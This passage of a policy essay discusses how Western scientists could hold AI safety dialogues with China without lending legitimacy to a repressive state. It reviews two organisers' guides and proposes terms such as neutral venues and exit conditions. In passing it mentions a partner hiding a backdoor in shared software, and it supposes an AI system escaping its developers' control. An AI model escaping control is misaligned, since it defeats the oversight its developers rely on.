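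### Advice that leaves legitimation out

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote *International AI safety dialogues*, a detailed guide for organisers, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It came out on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. They drew on the history of Pugwash and similar events, handbooks on track II diplomacy and their own knowledge of AI governance, but admitted that they had little experience of safety dialogues themselves.

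They warn of three harms. Participants might go home more excited by AI's power than worried about it. People who care about safety might lose influence because others see them as dealing with an adversary or running their own foreign policy. Finally, they warn that technical insights might spread to people who use them to build more powerful systems, but they think this risk is small because researchers can already share such insights at conferences.

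Guest and colleagues don't list raising the standing of a repressive government among the harms, in either the summary or the full text. When they discuss legitimacy, they mean that of the dialogue and the people who attend it. They worry that a dialogue could become "tainted", but only because it would then have less influence. The omission is surprising because people in Britain had been arguing for weeks about whether to invite China to Bletchley. Their second harm is the reverse of the benefit that Singer and colleagues describe. The same meeting could strengthen a scientist in Beijing and weaken her American colleague in Washington, as Pugwash weakened some of the Americans who attended.

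*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the other main guide, and covers which technical work rivals can safely share. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and two employees of the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. The paper considers four risks: the work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up or pull ahead, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opening to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

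| Area | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware or security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and how to report it | Governments may steer the drafting to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Building shared computing facilities for safety research | A partner can misuse or tamper with them |
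| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Good tests can reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas, though they don't rule out the others. Despite an apparent conflict, their view is compatible with the Carnegie Endowment's wish to start with testing if the talks are about how to design reliable tests. Bucknall and colleagues think basic research of this kind reveals little sensitive information.

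They don't claim that their list of risks is complete, and adding legitimation, which it omits, would change the ranking. Protocols leak the least technology, but they are public and political, and a government that helps write them gains the role in rule-making that Beijing wants. Verification looks better, because a government that lets outsiders check its claims gives something up for any standing it gains. One exception is verification work on identifying AI-generated media, since a method that records where a video came from could, depending on how it works, help the police find whoever made it.

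### Terms that could lower the cost

Holding a dialogue in a neutral country keeps either side's government from controlling the venue, cameras and seating as host. Guest and colleagues recommend a place that gives neither side "symbolic control", such as Singapore or Switzerland, although their reason is that people will speak more freely there. The drawback is that decision-makers are farther away. After the IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists could present their statements to senior Chinese officials in person, which would have been harder to arrange from Venice. Chinese participants may also need permission to travel.

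Scientists could also refuse to meet political leaders in front of cameras. State visits seem to improve a leader's image through publicity, so a meeting without pictures should do much less for it. But a member of the Politburo can do more about AI than anyone else the scientists will meet in Shanghai, and his office may insist on a photograph. If it does, the scientists could ask to approve any words the official summary attributes to them, which would have been useful to Hinton in 2025.

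Naming surveillance in the joint text makes it hard for anyone to present the signatures as approval of surveillance, but it could also end the dialogue. Chinese scientists might refuse to sign, or sign and suffer for it at home, and a surveillance-linked institute that did sign could cite the text as false evidence of its own good conduct. Guest and colleagues advise participants to set aside wider disagreements between their countries to make progress on AI, though they call this a difficult trade-off. As a compromise, the Western scientists could publish a separate statement on surveillance under their own names. This would protect their Chinese colleagues, but state media could ignore it more easily than a sentence in the joint text.

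Participants can publish their own accounts of meetings without anyone's permission. If Hinton had posted a few paragraphs on the day he met Shanghai's Party secretary, reporters could have compared them with the official version. Few people would read such an account, but they would include the journalists and specialists most likely to write about the visit. But many dialogues follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Chinese participants might also speak less freely if they expected a foreigner to write about the meeting. Participants could agree beforehand that each may publish only their own remarks.

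Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, written for charitable donors, notes that states have used unofficial talks to influence foreign peace movements, and it adds some simple precautions. Organisers should warn participants that some of the people they meet have several roles and may report everything to their governments. They should also ask for evidence when someone makes a claim about a country's capabilities, and discuss afterwards what to believe. These measures make it less likely that a scientist will come home and repeat an official line in good faith. But they could also make a dialogue feel like an interrogation and damage the trust it needs.

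Screening partner laboratories keeps the worst suppliers from citing a dialogue as a credential, and a rule based on conduct would do this without treating all Chinese institutions alike. Screening works less well for a network. If one member of the China AI Safety and Development Association failed, organisers would have to overlook the failure or stop working with the association, which is China's official counterpart. They could avoid this choice by partnering with a single member, such as Tsinghua's governance institute. That would give the state a little less recognition, but it might offend the members left out.

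The last term is that the foreign participants agree in advance on what would make them leave. Without such an agreement, each new problem looks too small to justify walking out, especially to people who want to be invited back. The conditions should be few and easy to check. For example, scientists might withdraw if a host attributes an endorsement to them and refuses to correct it, or if the authorities detain a participant for what he said at the meeting. The 1989 readmission of Soviet psychiatrists is an encouraging precedent for clear conditions, but Beijing has less to lose if a few scientists stop visiting, so the threat would be weaker.

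Exit conditions can also end contact just when both countries need it. For example, the detention of a participant might trigger an exit in the same week that an AI system escapes its developers' control. Organisers could instead suspend conference appearances and joint statements first and keep a few people in private contact, which would deny the government publicity while still letting the scientists warn each other.
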